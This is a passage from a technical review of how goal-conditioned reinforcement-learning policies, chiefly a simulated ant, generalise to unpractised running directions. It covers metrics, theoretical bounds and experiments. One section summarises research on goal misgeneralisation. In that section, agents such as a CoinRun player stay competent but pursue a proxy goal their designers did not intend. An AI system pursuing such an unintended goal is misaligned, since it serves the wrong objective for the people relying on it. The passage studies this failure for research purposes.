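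Blending gaits creates a similar problem. Suppose an ant trained at 0 and 90 degrees responds to a command of 45 degrees by moving at the average of its two trained velocities. It heads in the right direction but at 0.71 of its normal speed, so it earns the same reward as the nearest-direction policy. More generally, if the trained speeds are equal, no weighted average of the trained velocities can earn more than the nearest trained direction. Real gaits may not combine this way, and a blended gait could run at full speed. But a score equal to the baseline does not prove that the ant ignored the difference between the command and its nearest trained direction.

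To detect memorisation, the researcher can plot the ant's achieved heading against the commanded heading. The achieved heading is the angle of the ant's average horizontal velocity over the episode, leaving out the first strides. For a policy that steers, the points lie on a straight diagonal line. For a policy that always moves in the nearest of its eight trained directions, they form a staircase, with flat steps 45 degrees wide and jumps halfway between neighbouring trained directions. For a policy that ignores its command, they form a horizontal line.

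A line parallel to the diagonal but a few degrees above it means that the ant steers but veers consistently to one side. A smooth curve that meets the diagonal only at the trained directions suggests that the policy blends between them imperfectly. The plot needs enough test directions to show its shape. With only one halfway between each pair of neighbouring trained directions, a staircase can be hard to tell from a line with some noise.

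The angular error summarises the plot in one number. It is the smaller of the two angles between the commanded and achieved headings, so a command of 350 degrees and a heading of 10 give an error of 20, not 340. For the nearest-direction policy with n evenly spaced directions, it averages 90/n degrees over the circle, or 11.25 degrees for n = 8. On Li and colleagues' split, it would average 12.5 degrees over the 72 new directions if all 80 were evenly spaced. A policy that steered to within 2 degrees would have a clearly lower error, but the two policies' returns would differ by only about 3 per cent. This is because the error grows in proportion to the offset, while the loss of reward grows roughly with the square of the offset and is therefore tiny at small angles.

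Some experiments instead count successes, meaning episodes that end within a set tolerance of the goal. The tolerance has to be small compared with the distance between training goals. With n evenly spaced training directions and a tolerance of t degrees, the nearest-direction policy succeeds on a share nt/180 of the circle, up to a maximum of 1. With eight directions, the share is 22 per cent for a tolerance of 5 degrees and 67 per cent for 15. At 22.5 degrees or more, the policy succeeds in every direction, so the test cannot detect memorisation.

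The same problem can affect goals that are positions. In one of Jeong and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm has to bring its tip within 5 centimetres of a goal. The goals are the centres of cells measuring 4 by 2 by 5 centimetres. If a held-out cell shares a face with a trained one, their centres are at most 5 centimetres apart, so an arm that went exactly to the trained goal would also count as reaching the held-out one. Using a smaller tolerance, or measuring the distance to the goal, would distinguish an arm that went to the held-out goal from one that went to the trained goal.

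Evaluations should report the error in the worst direction as well as the average. The gait-blending experiment described earlier missed one target by 77.5 degrees, which a mean over its 24 headings would largely hide. For a policy trained on eight directions, the largest angular error is more useful than the lowest return, because the nearest-direction policy still earns 0.92 of the full reward in its worst direction, where it is 22.5 degrees off.

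Heading alone can also be misleading. An ant that runs in exactly the commanded direction but falls a quarter of the way through the episode has no angular error, and the heading of an ant that barely moves is mostly noise. Researchers should therefore report speed and the share of episodes that end in a fall, and exclude headings measured below a minimum speed.

### Losing the skill or using it towards the wrong goal

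An ant that fails a held-out command may have lost its ability to run, or it may run well but in the wrong direction. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction for reinforcement learning in general. In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything useful in the new situation, whereas in goal misgeneralisation it remains competent but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

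Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

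That behaviour could mean the agent had learned either to run right or to run to the end wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, as expected if it had learned a direction. The training algorithm also used a critic, a second network that estimates future reward, and its estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no clear difference to the estimates.

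The researchers also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it by accident. Like the nearest-direction policy, this baseline shows how much success is possible without the ability being tested. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than the baseline predicted, so they had not learned to ignore it altogether. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

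In a maze version, the agent trained with cheese in the top right corner and still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agents improved as the region grew, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

The nearest-direction policy fails in the same way. When commanded to run at 60 degrees, it runs at 45, with the speed and balance it learned in training. Its behaviour fits a reward for velocity along the trained direction nearest to the command. This reward differs from the intended one only on held-out commands, so training does not favour the intended one.

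Langosco and colleagues define the distinction using probabilities. Given a record τ of the agent's behaviour, they calculate how likely it would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal:

p_agent(τ) = sum over goals R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) is calculated in the same way as p_agent(τ), but by summing over fixed rules of behaviour that were not optimised for any goal. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new situation is low and p_agent is on average higher than p_device. In a test in a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as one that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 0.0674.

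By this definition, an ant that runs in the nearest trained direction is a clear case only when that direction is far from the commanded one. If it trained on one half of the circle and the command points to the middle of the other half, it runs well but earns no reward. If it trained on eight evenly spaced directions, the same behaviour always earns at least 0.92 of the full reward, which is hard to call low.

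The nearest-direction policy has memorised which directions to run in, but it can still react to a stumble and keep running. A policy that instead memorised and replayed a fixed list of torques would fall as soon as something disturbed it, and it would probably count as a device under the definition.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose. For an ant, the measurements from the previous section are an easier way to tell whether the policy is pursuing the wrong goal or has lost the ability to run well. Normal speed, few falls and a heading close to a trained direction suggest the wrong goal, while low speed or frequent falls suggest lost ability. An ant that runs well in a direction that is neither commanded nor trained is harder to classify.

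The two problems may need different remedies. More practice at balancing and turning could help an ant that falls on unfamiliar commands, but an ant that runs in the nearest trained direction would only run faster in the wrong direction. That second ant needs training commands that reward it for responding to smaller differences in angle. The CoinRun result suggests that a small share of varied commands might be enough, although the 2 per cent figure may not carry over to ants. The researcher would also need to keep some arcs of the circle out of training to leave directions for a held-out test.

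### When blending is good enough

If blending neighbouring gaits brings the robot within a few degrees of any heading an operator commands, all round the circle, it makes no practical difference to the user whether the policy has a general ability to steer or eight gaits that mix well. Blending can also be a deliberate part of training, as in the virtual tasks that Kim and colleagues create by mixing task codes.

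Memorisation alone may be enough for some uses. An ant with eight trained directions can approximate a heading of 67.5 degrees by alternating between 45 and 90 degrees for equal times. Ignoring time lost in the turns, it makes 92 per cent as much progress as it would by running straight. A separate controller could choose the commands and correct the ant's course. Without such corrections, an ant that runs 10 metres on a heading 22.5 degrees off course ends up 3.8 metres to one side, which matters more in a corridor than in an open field.

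This argument holds only when the commands stay between trained directions. Kim and colleagues' weights for two codes add up to 1 and can range from −0.5 to 1.5, which allows some extrapolation. If the codes for 0 and 90 degrees combined like arrows pointing in those directions, the mixtures would reach from about −18 to 108 degrees. That range includes the test at 45 degrees but not those at 135 and 315. The learned codes may not combine this way, so the policy might still reach 135 and 315 degrees, but a good result at 45 degrees would be no reason to expect that.

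## What theory says about reaching unpractised directions

A policy that has learned to steer and one that has memorised its training directions can have the same training return, so the reward alone does not favour the first. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, regard generalising from a few contexts as impossible unless the problem has structure the method can use. A direction task has a lot of structure, but each argument that uses it needs assumptions that ordinary experiments can easily violate.

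### How the goal enters the network

Beck and colleagues' warning about on-off switches follows from the arithmetic of training. Let g_j be 1 when direction j is the command and 0 otherwise. The network's first layer multiplies g_j by a weight U_ij and adds the result to hidden unit i. Training changes the weight according to its gradient, which for one training example is

gradient of U_ij = e_i × g_j

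where e_i is the rate at which the training loss changes with the input to unit i. A held-out direction has g_j = 0 in every training episode, so its weights never receive a gradient from the reward. They keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if the algorithm steadily shrinks all weights. Turning the switch on at test time therefore adds either noise or almost nothing. A held-out direction 1 degree from a trained one fares no better than one 90 degrees away.

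A raw angle avoids this problem, but it jumps from 360 back to 0, so 350 and 0 are far apart as numbers even though the directions are only 10 degrees apart. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2018) argues that such breaks can make a representation harder for a network to fit, and *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) notes that continuous representations have reduced errors.

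Suppose an ant's policy receives the goal direction as a raw angle and trains at 0, 45, 90 and so on up to 315 degrees. Nothing in training ties its response at 350 degrees to its response at 0, so it must extrapolate over the eighth of the circle between 315 and 360. A researcher who wanted to keep the raw angle could label east as both 0 and 360 during training.

The pair (cos θ, sin θ) changes continuously with direction, but every held-out direction lies outside the convex hull of the trained directions, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For eight evenly spaced directions, the hull is an octagon with its corners on the unit circle, and each held-out direction lies on the circle between two corners. The same is true for any choice of trained directions, because an average of different unit vectors is always shorter than one. For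 example, the average of east and north is (0.5, 0.5), while the command for north-east is (0.71, 0.71).

Whether a test counts as interpolation therefore depends on the encoding. For an ant trained at 0 and 90 degrees, a command of 45 degrees is inside the trained range of angles but outside the convex hull of the trained arrows. It counts as interpolation under the rule given earlier for directions on a circle, because that rule allows any positive multiples of the trained arrows. The convex hull requires the multiples to add up to 1, and here they add up to 1.41. Checking each coordinate against its trained limits can give a different result from either rule. The 45-degree command passes this check, but if the ant trained at 0 and 120 degrees, a command of 90 degrees fails because its second coordinate is 1 and the largest in training was 0.87.

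A policy may still work on commands outside the hull. With n evenly spaced trained directions, the farthest command is only 1 − cos(π/n) from the hull, which is 0.08 for eight directions and 0.29 for four. If the network's output were a constant plus fixed multiples of the command's two coordinates, the outputs for three trained directions would determine the output for every command. Two trained directions would not determine the output for any other direction. Real networks are more complicated, and the torques for running north-east need not be a fixed mixture of those for running north and east. A continuous encoding therefore makes sensible behaviour between trained directions possible, but doesn't guarantee it.

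### Rewards that are linear in the direction

At each step, the direction reward equals φ · w, where φ is a list of measured features and w is a list of weights that defines the task. Several theorems apply to rewards of this form. For the ant, φ is the horizontal velocity and w is the commanded arrow. A control cost can be included as an extra feature whose weight is the same for every command.

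Borsa, Barreto and colleagues build on this form in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2018). The successor features of a policy π are the features it can expect to accumulate after taking action a in state s:

ψ^π(s, a) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, an ant that runs steadily east at 3 metres per second has successor features of about (300, 0). The dot product of these features with w gives the policy's expected discounted return for any command. For a command of 60 degrees, the return is about 150, and the researcher can calculate this without running the ant again.

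Generalised policy improvement turns such calculations into a new policy. The agent stores the successor features of each policy it has learned. Given a new command w, it computes ψ · w at each step for every stored policy and every possible action, and takes the action with the highest result. The resulting policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best stored policy if the successor features are exact. An ant with eight stored gaits would therefore earn at least the cos δ share of reward that the policy for the nearest direction earns.

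It might not earn any more reward. Borsa and colleagues show why with a traveller who wants coffee, food or a mixture of the two. One place serves the best coffee, with features (1, 0), and another the best food, with features (0, 1). Five more places serve both, and their feature vectors also have length one. To reach those five, the traveller must first explore, which subtracts ε from each feature. The agent trains on two goals, coffee alone and food alone, and learns to go straight to the matching place.

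Now suppose the traveller wants both equally. Exploring and then choosing the middle place would earn a reward of 1 − 1.41ε, while going straight for coffee earns 0.71. But the calculation assumes that after exploring, the traveller will follow one of the stored policies and end up at the coffee place or the restaurant. Under that assumption exploring only lowers the reward, so the traveller never explores. The reward is then exactly the cosine of the angle to the nearest trained task, which is the same as memorisation earns on these commands.

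The review *Predictive representations* (2024) states the guarantee for any new task in the span of the training tasks, meaning any task whose weights can be made by multiplying the training tasks' weights by positive or negative numbers and adding the results. East and north span the plane, so this covers a command of 225 degrees. But both trained gaits move away from that direction, and the theorem guarantees only as much reward as the better one earns, which is −0.71 of the full reward.

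An agent needs the right features even to calculate how well its existing policies serve a new direction. *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* (2023) reports that an earlier method, which uses predictions of the training rewards as features, had little success with zero-shot transfer. On the ant, such features would capture both components of velocity if the training rewards were for running east and north. If the rewards were for running forward and backward, the features would capture only one component, and the agent could not calculate how well its gaits serve a sideways command.

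### A bound on the loss, and why it is loose

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proved a limit on how far generalised policy improvement can fall short of the best possible policy, and Borsa and colleagues restate it in a slightly more general form. If the successor features are exact, then for a new task w′

loss ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × φ_max × (distance from w′ to the nearest trained task)

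where φ_max is the largest size the features can have, which for the ant is its top speed. If the learned successor features contain errors, a further term adds the largest of them.

Two unit vectors separated by an angle δ are a distance 2 sin(δ/2) apart. An ant that always ran at its top speed s in the commanded direction would have a discounted return of s/(1 − γ). Dividing the bound by that return gives a maximum loss of 4 sin(δ/2), as a fraction of the return. The table compares this with the loss of a policy that runs in the nearest trained direction.

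| Angular offset | Distance between tasks | Loss the bound allows | Loss of the nearest-direction policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| 22.5° | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 45° | 0.77 | 1.53 | 0.29 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.00 |

An ant that stands still has a loss of 1, and the bound allows more than that beyond about 29 degrees. Beyond 60 degrees it rules out nothing, because it allows a loss of more than 2, which is the loss from running at full speed in the opposite direction.

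The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up a mismatch over time. Chapman and colleagues show this step in their proof of a related theorem. If two reward functions differ by at most m at any step, the values of a fixed policy under them differ by at most m now plus γ times the same difference one step later. Solving for the difference gives a maximum of m/(1 − γ), or 100m when γ is 0.99. The bound on successor features is twice this because its proof changes the reward from the new command to the trained one and back.

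This bound assumes the largest possible mismatch at every step, but the real mismatch is much smaller for an ant that runs steadily. At an offset of 22.5 degrees, the arrow from the trained command to the new one has length 0.39, but it is almost perpendicular to the ant's motion, so the ant's reward falls by only 0.08 times its speed. With a top speed of 3 metres per second and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 234 out of 300, while the nearest-direction policy loses 23. The gap is even larger in the traveller's problem, where γ = 1 makes the bound infinite but the agent never loses more than 0.29.

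The bound also helps explain what a goal-conditioned network adds. Borsa and colleagues train a network that takes the task as an input and outputs successor features, so it can be queried at a new command. Doing so reduces the distance to the nearest task to zero, but the network's error may be large at an unpractised command. Using only trained commands keeps the error small but does not reduce the distance. The theorem does not give the size of the network's error on a held-out direction, which a direction test is meant to measure.

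The ant's physics must also stay the same between training and testing. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the bound to tasks with different physics by adding two terms that depend on how much the physics has changed. Both terms are zero when only the commanded direction changes, but they would matter if the test also gave the ant a heavier torso or a slippery floor.

### What smoothness can add

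A network trained at one command may do well at nearby commands if they call for similar behaviour. Chapman and colleagues make this precise for an agent trained in a single context c₀. Their method uses the derivatives of the reward and the physics with respect to the context to estimate what each recorded step would have looked like in a nearby context c. The resulting error in a fixed policy's estimated value grows with the square of the distance between c and c₀.

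The theorem assumes that the agent can observe those derivatives and that the reward, physics and policy are all smooth. It also needs the discount factor to satisfy

γ < 1 / (L_T × (1 + L_π))

where L_T limits how fast small differences in state or action grow in one step, and L_π limits how sharply the policy reacts to a change in state. With γ = 0.99 and L_π = 1, L_T must be below about 0.51, so small differences have to shrink quickly. A walking robot probably violates this, since two almost identical postures can lead to a stride and a fall.

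In the ant direction task, the derivative of the reward with respect to the command is the ant's velocity v. If the command shifts by Δc, the reward changes from r to exactly r + v · Δc. Chapman and colleagues trained with a base command of due east and shifts of length 0.1, which turn the command by at most 5.7 degrees. Directions that close to east were no longer held out, because the agent trained on their correct rewards.

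The same formula would give the correct reward for a command to run due west. But the recorded experience comes from an ant learning to run east, and may contain no examples of running west. The ant could therefore have a correct reward for running west without experience of how to do it, and generalised policy improvement is limited in the same way.

### A floor that looks the same from every heading

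On a flat, uniform floor, turning the ant and its command together by the same angle changes nothing that affects the best action. Mavalankar (2020), in *Goal-Conditioned Batch Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Invariant Locomotion*, uses this property to generate training data in new directions. Write R_α s for the state s after turning the whole ant, including its velocity, by an angle α. The best policy π* can then satisfy

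π*(R_α s, θ + α) = π*(s, θ)

One trained direction could therefore be enough. To run at 60 degrees, the agent would rotate its observation by −60 degrees and pass it to the policy that runs east. This works only if the policy can run east whichever way the body faces. An ant that faces east and is commanded to run at 60 degrees is equivalent to one that faces −60 degrees and is commanded to run east. If every training episode began with the body facing east, the policy may never have practised running east from that orientation. A robot that can run one way and turn can go anywhere on a flat floor, but its training has to include either turning or running sideways.

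An ordinary network has this symmetry only if it learns it in training. *Subequivariant Graph Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments* (2023) compares an ordinary network with one that has rotational symmetry built into its structure. Both were trained with the robot's starting heading fixed at 0 degrees, then tested on arbitrary headings. The symmetric network generalised well, while the ordinary network's performance dropped rapidly and was especially poor at 180 degrees.

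*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) finds a similar contrast in models that predict motion. After training on one wedge of orientations, the symmetric model predicted an object's rotation with an error of 0.563 throughout the circle. The ordinary model's error rose from 0.77 in the trained wedge to 2.33 in the worst orientation. These are prediction errors, so they do not show how well a policy using either model would steer.

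### When the goal is relative to the body

A researcher can give an ant its goal as a compass direction θ or as an angle relative to its body. If the body's heading is h, the relative goal is

β = θ − h

If the only training command is due east but each episode starts with the body facing a random direction, β takes values all round the circle. The policy therefore practises every relative direction, even though it is trained on only one compass direction.

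If the other observations are also relative to the body, the policy cannot distinguish a command to go north from a command to go east. Its expected return is the same for every compass direction, whether it runs well or falls over immediately. The encoding therefore makes the generalisation gap zero, and a test on held-out compass directions does not measure how well the policy steers to unpractised goals.

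With a compass-based goal, the input would be (1, 0) in all the same episodes, and the policy could ignore it, like any policy trained on a single command. The experience is identical in the two cases, so whether the policy can use it for a new direction depends only on the encoding.

Fixing the starting heading reduces this leak but may not remove it. An ant that starts facing east and turns to face a command of 90 degrees passes through every relative angle from 90 degrees down to 0, including a held-out angle of 60 degrees. Recording β at every training step would show which relative directions the policy has practised. The researcher could then report results separately for the directions it has not practised.

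### Learning a symmetry from a few rotations

A network without built-in symmetry can learn it approximately from rotated copies of a task. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues study a two-jointed robot arm that must move its hand to a goal. The shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around the goal, and the best torques are the same wherever it sits. A hand-written teacher solves the task from a few evenly spaced shoulder positions. The researchers train a new network to copy the teacher's actions, then test it with the shoulder anywhere on the circle.

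Their theorem bounds the loss in terms of κ, the largest distance from any rotation to the nearest trained one. For rotations in a plane, that distance is again 2 sin(δ/2), so we can calculate κ from the spacing.

| Trained shoulder positions | κ | Return in training | Return in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The shortfall drops from 0.78 to 0.39 and then to 0.05. Between four and eight positions, it falls much faster than κ. Averaging the outputs of independently trained networks also helps. With four trained positions, averaging over 100 networks raised the test return from 0.78 to 0.98.

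The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks, a teacher that is optimal in every trained position, and a condition on the discount factor like the one in Chapman and colleagues. It also requires the best action to stay the same under rotation. The arm meets this requirement because the whole scene rotates. In a compass-direction test where the ant always starts facing east, only the command rotates, and the best torques change with the command, so the theorem does not apply. The experiment suggests that four to eight evenly spaced examples can teach a rotational symmetry, but it does not show that they can teach an ant new gaits.

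### What the ant's four legs add

The ant's body is symmetric, with four similar legs spaced a quarter-turn apart. Shifting every leg's joint readings and torques to the next leg changes a gait that runs at a relative angle β into one that runs at β + 90 degrees. Mirroring the gait changes β to −β. A single gait at 20 degrees therefore gives eight gaits, at 20, 70, 110, 160, 200, 250, 290 and 340 degrees, without the body having to turn.

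Relabelling the ant's legs can turn a gait that runs straight towards one leg into gaits that run towards each of the other three, but not into a gait that runs between two legs. A similar limit applies in Kim and colleagues' four-direction task. If the ant keeps its body facing the same way, the symmetry maps the trained directions only onto each other, not onto the diagonals used for testing.

Because the ant's four legs are arranged symmetrically, it never has to turn more than 45 degrees to line one up with the commanded direction, provided it can run towards any of them. But an ordinary network has separate inputs and outputs for each leg, with no built-in link between them. It has to learn the four versions of a gait separately, unless the researcher builds the symmetry into the network or adds copies of the training data with the legs relabelled.

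### Bounds for tasks outside the training distribution

Theorems about meta-reinforcement learning cover a wider range of problems, because they need neither linear rewards nor symmetry. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) bounds the gap between return on the training tasks and return on test tasks from a different distribution. It assumes that the training tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, with finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The agent may adapt to each test task, so the result is not specific to zero-shot testing.

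The bound has three parts. One measures how much the learned starting point depends on the particular training tasks, and shrinks as their number grows. Another measures how much each adapted policy depends on its own task, and remains even with unlimited training tasks. The part that matters most for held-out directions is

√(2D) / (1 − γ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the training distribution P differs from the test distribution Q. More training tasks from P do not reduce it. Liu breaks D down into differences in starting states, physics and rewards, and only the rewards differ between directions.

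D is infinite whenever P includes tasks that Q excludes. The bound is therefore infinite if the training and held-out directions do not overlap, whether they are 1 degree apart or 90. Testing on all directions makes the bound finite but hardly useful. With 8 trained directions among 80 equally likely test directions, D is ln 10, or 2.3, and this part of the bound is 2.1/(1 − γ), more than twice the highest possible return of 1/(1 − γ). Even ignoring the other parts, the bound would be informative only if more than 61 per cent of the test directions had been in training.

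Liu offers another bound that avoids the infinite term, for an agent trained on a broad set of tasks and tested on some of them. The bound suggests that adding training tasks may not help unless enough of them are relevant to the test. A held-out direction test does not fit this setting, because none of its test directions appear in training.

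## Experiments with simulated walking robots

Only experiments can show how well a trained simulated ant runs in a direction it has not practised. Researchers have tried training ants on imagined directions, letting their networks change during the test, retraining part of the network, and training ants on rotated recordings of walking. Most of these agents receive some data from the test direction, so few experiments are zero-shot. Three of the five papers report their ant results only as curves.

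### Practising imagined directions

A simulated ant that trains on a few real directions can also train on imagined ones. Kim and colleagues create these with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a batch of recorded steps into a task code of ten numbers. The decoder predicts the reward and the next state from a state, an action and a task code. The policy chooses actions based on the state and the task code.

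To imagine a new task, the algorithm picks two training directions and mixes their codes:

z = a·z₁ + (1 − a)·z₂

The decoder then estimates the reward each recorded step would have earned under the mixed code, and the policy trains on the steps with these estimated rewards as well as on the original data. For example, if an ant commanded to run east briefly drifted north-east, the decoder should predict a high reward for that drift under a code halfway between east and north.

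If the codes combine like vectors, half of east plus half of north is a vector of length 0.71 pointing north-east, so the imagined reward is 0.71 times the true reward for running north-east. Scaling a reward does not change which behaviour maximises it, so the policy would in effect practise the held-out direction.

The idea of mixing codes comes from Latent Dynamics Mixture, a method that Lee and Chung published in 2021. A setting called β limits the weight a to the range from (1 − β)/2 to (1 + β)/2. With β = 1, the weight stays between 0 and 1, so the algorithm generates imagined tasks only between the two training tasks. Kim and colleagues use β = 2, which also allows some tasks beyond them.

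Kim and colleagues found that data imagined in the older way often failed to preserve the task. When the encoder processed the data, it often returned a code quite different from the mixed code used to generate them. Their method penalises this difference. It also trains a discriminator, a network that distinguishes real steps from imagined ones, and trains the decoder to produce steps that the discriminator classifies as real.

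Training also makes the distance between two tasks' codes match the average difference between the tasks' rewards over the same recorded steps. For two directions with arrows d₁ and d₂, the difference at a step with velocity v is |v · (d₁ − d₂)|. If the recorded velocities point equally often in every direction, the average difference is proportional to the straight-line distance between the arrows, and the codes for east, north, west and south would form a square. In the plot for the ant with four trained directions, the learned codes line up by direction.

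Latent Dynamics Mixture generates imagined rewards but not imagined next states. This does not put it at a disadvantage in the ant-direction tasks, where only the reward changes between tasks. Any advantage that Kim and colleagues' method has over it there must come from the better-behaved codes, the extra training losses, or the underlying algorithm, since their method builds on PEARL and Latent Dynamics Mixture builds on VariBad. Kim and colleagues removed the components of their method one at a time in tasks that varied a robot's running speed or body mass, and every removal lowered the return. They did not publish the same test for ant directions, so it is unclear which component helps in those tasks.

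At test time, the ant infers the direction from two exploration episodes, in which it acts on mixed codes that change every 20 steps so that it tries several headings. The return counts only from the third episode onward, so the test is not zero-shot. But the network's weights stay fixed throughout, so the ant has to run in the new direction without retraining.

Kim and colleagues trained each method five times and compared theirs with eight others, including MAML, PEARL, VariBad and Latent Dynamics Mixture. They report that their method clearly beat the rest on held-out tasks, and that the others struggled most when the ant had trained in only two directions. They name three tasks in which their method came close to its oracle, but these include neither ant direction task. They show the ant results only as curves.

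Suppose the ant trained at 0 and 90 degrees ran perfectly at 45 degrees but did no better than the nearest-direction policy at 135 and 315 degrees. Its average would be (1 + 0.71 + 0.71)/3, or 0.80 of the full reward. Only a higher average would be evidence that it had done more than blend its two trained gaits.

Even a higher average might not show a general ability to steer. If the codes combine like vectors, the imagined tasks come within 27 degrees of the two outer test directions, and an ant that ran in the nearest real or imagined direction would average 0.93. The comparison with Latent Dynamics Mixture is also hard to interpret, because Kim and colleagues ran that older method with its default settings. If those settings kept β at 1, it never trained outside the quarter-circle between the trained directions.

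### Learning from recordings of half the circle

Jeong and colleagues tested their agent on directions 54 to 90 degrees from the nearest trained one, and the agent learned entirely from stored data. For each direction, they trained a separate specialist for a million steps with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. At each of 19 points during the specialist's training, they recorded 50 episodes of up to 200 steps, for a total of up to 190,000 steps per direction. The agent trained only on the recordings from the 20 rear-facing directions.

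During the test, the encoder takes recordings from the held-out direction and produces a task code. The policy, whose weights stay fixed, acts on that code. The recordings come from a specialist trained in that direction, so they give the agent much more information than a command would. Part of the encoder's training discourages it from identifying a task by the specialist's states and actions alone, which should make the code depend mainly on the rewards.

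Like Kim and colleagues, Jeong and colleagues train the policy on imagined tasks, but they create them by pushing codes outwards from the centre of the training batch:

z′ = z + α · σ · (D / D̄)² · n

Here D is the distance of the code z from the centre, D̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of these distances, and n is an arrow of length one pointing from the centre towards z. The setting α is 1.5 for both the ant and the humanoid. Because of the square, a code at twice the average distance moves four times as far as one at the average distance.

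Ten decoders, each trained on a different random sample of the data, then simulate three steps of movement under the pushed code. Their predictions may be poor because none was trained on such a code. Policy training therefore weights each simulated step by 1/(1 + λu), where u is the variance of the ten predictions and λ sets how much that variance reduces the weight. The critic trains only on real steps.

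Pushing the codes outwards probably does not produce front-facing tasks. If the codes were arranged by direction on a circle, pushing the two ends of the rear half-circle away from its centre would turn them towards the front, but never closer than about 57 degrees to straight ahead. The test directions all lie within 45 degrees of straight ahead, so no imagined task would have a goal in that range.

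The real codes do not seem to have this layout. If they did, the codes for the test directions would be, on average, about 2.2 times as far from the centre as those for the trained directions. Jeong and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.08 for the ant, so it is unclear which directions the pushed codes represent, if any.

The experiments compared the new method with five older ones, which differ mainly in how they train the encoder. A sixth older method, MerPO, also retrains its policy on the recordings from the test direction. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation over five training runs, or six for MerPO.

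| Method | Ant, trained | Ant, held-out | Humanoid, trained | Humanoid, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline PEARL | 183 ± 39 | −31 ± 33 | 688 ± 74 | 687 ± 58 |
| FOCAL | 589 ± 20 | 68 ± 58 | 550 ± 44 | 499 ± 75 |
| CSRO | 547 ± 49 | −17 ± 125 | 632 ± 47 | 624 ± 83 |
| UNICORN | 321 ± 45 | −49 ± 67 | 616 ± 46 | 580 ± 79 |
| ER-TRL | 605 ± 34 | 67 ± 48 | 529 ± 61 | 457 ± 45 |
| MerPO | 678 ± 34 | 70 ± 18 | 652 ± 51 | 577 ± 68 |
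| Jeong and colleagues | 617 ± 29 | 139 ± 25 | 858 ± 43 | 806 ± 97 |

On the ant's held-out directions, the new method scores about 70 points higher than the next three methods. The gap is between 2.5 and 5 times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably not due to chance. But every method loses most of its return between trained and held-out directions, even MerPO, which retrains on data from the test direction.

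The specialists' returns give a rough benchmark for a good score. Jeong and colleagues found that CSRO's return was 26 per cent lower than the specialists' on trained directions and 91 per cent lower on held-out ones. If the specialists do about equally well in every direction, CSRO's return of 547 on trained directions implies that theirs is about 740. The new method's 139 would then be less than a fifth of that.

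An ant would collect a survival bonus of 200 by standing still, and no method's average score on the held-out directions reaches that. If the scores are plain totals (the paper calls them normalised returns) and contact penalties are negligible, even the new method, which scores highest, does worse on average than standing still.

The humanoid's scores may mostly reflect its survival bonus of 5 per step, which stops if it falls. If the other reward terms roughly cancel, the new method's return of 806 means its humanoid stayed up for about 161 of the 200 steps, while Offline PEARL's 687 means about 137. The new method may score higher only because its humanoid falls later.

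One of the paper's tests fits this explanation. Jeong and colleagues replaced the outward push with a push in a random direction, which scored higher than the original on the humanoid but lower on the other five tasks. If the outward push helped because it simulated front-facing tasks, a random push should have done worse on the humanoid. Practice with any unfamiliar codes may make the humanoid steadier.

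The choice of settings could also have favoured the new method. Jeong and colleagues set α, λ and two other values separately for each task and do not describe how they chose them. The ten headings they left unused could have served as validation directions.

Disagreement among the decoders may be a useful warning that a policy is likely to fail. Its rank correlation with CSRO's shortfall was 0.55 across the 30 ant directions, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0.77 within the ten held-out directions. The distance of a code from the centre had no such relationship. A researcher could use the disagreement to flag difficult directions before running the robot, but would still need some data from each direction to obtain its code.

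### Networks that keep changing after training

The ants in both of those studies kept the same network weights during the test. In *FireFly-P*, Li and colleagues use a spiking neural network, whose units communicate by brief pulses, and let its connection weights change as the ant moves. Each unit has a trace S, a fading record of its recent pulses. At every step, the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i changes by

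Δw = α·S_j·S_i + β·S_j + γ·S_i + δ

The first term depends on both units having been active recently, the next two each depend on one unit, and the last is a constant drift. Every connection has its own four coefficients. An evolutionary search tries many sets of coefficients and favours those that make the ant perform well in its eight training directions. The coefficients are then fixed. The weights start at zero when the ant begins to operate, so it has to learn to walk as it goes.

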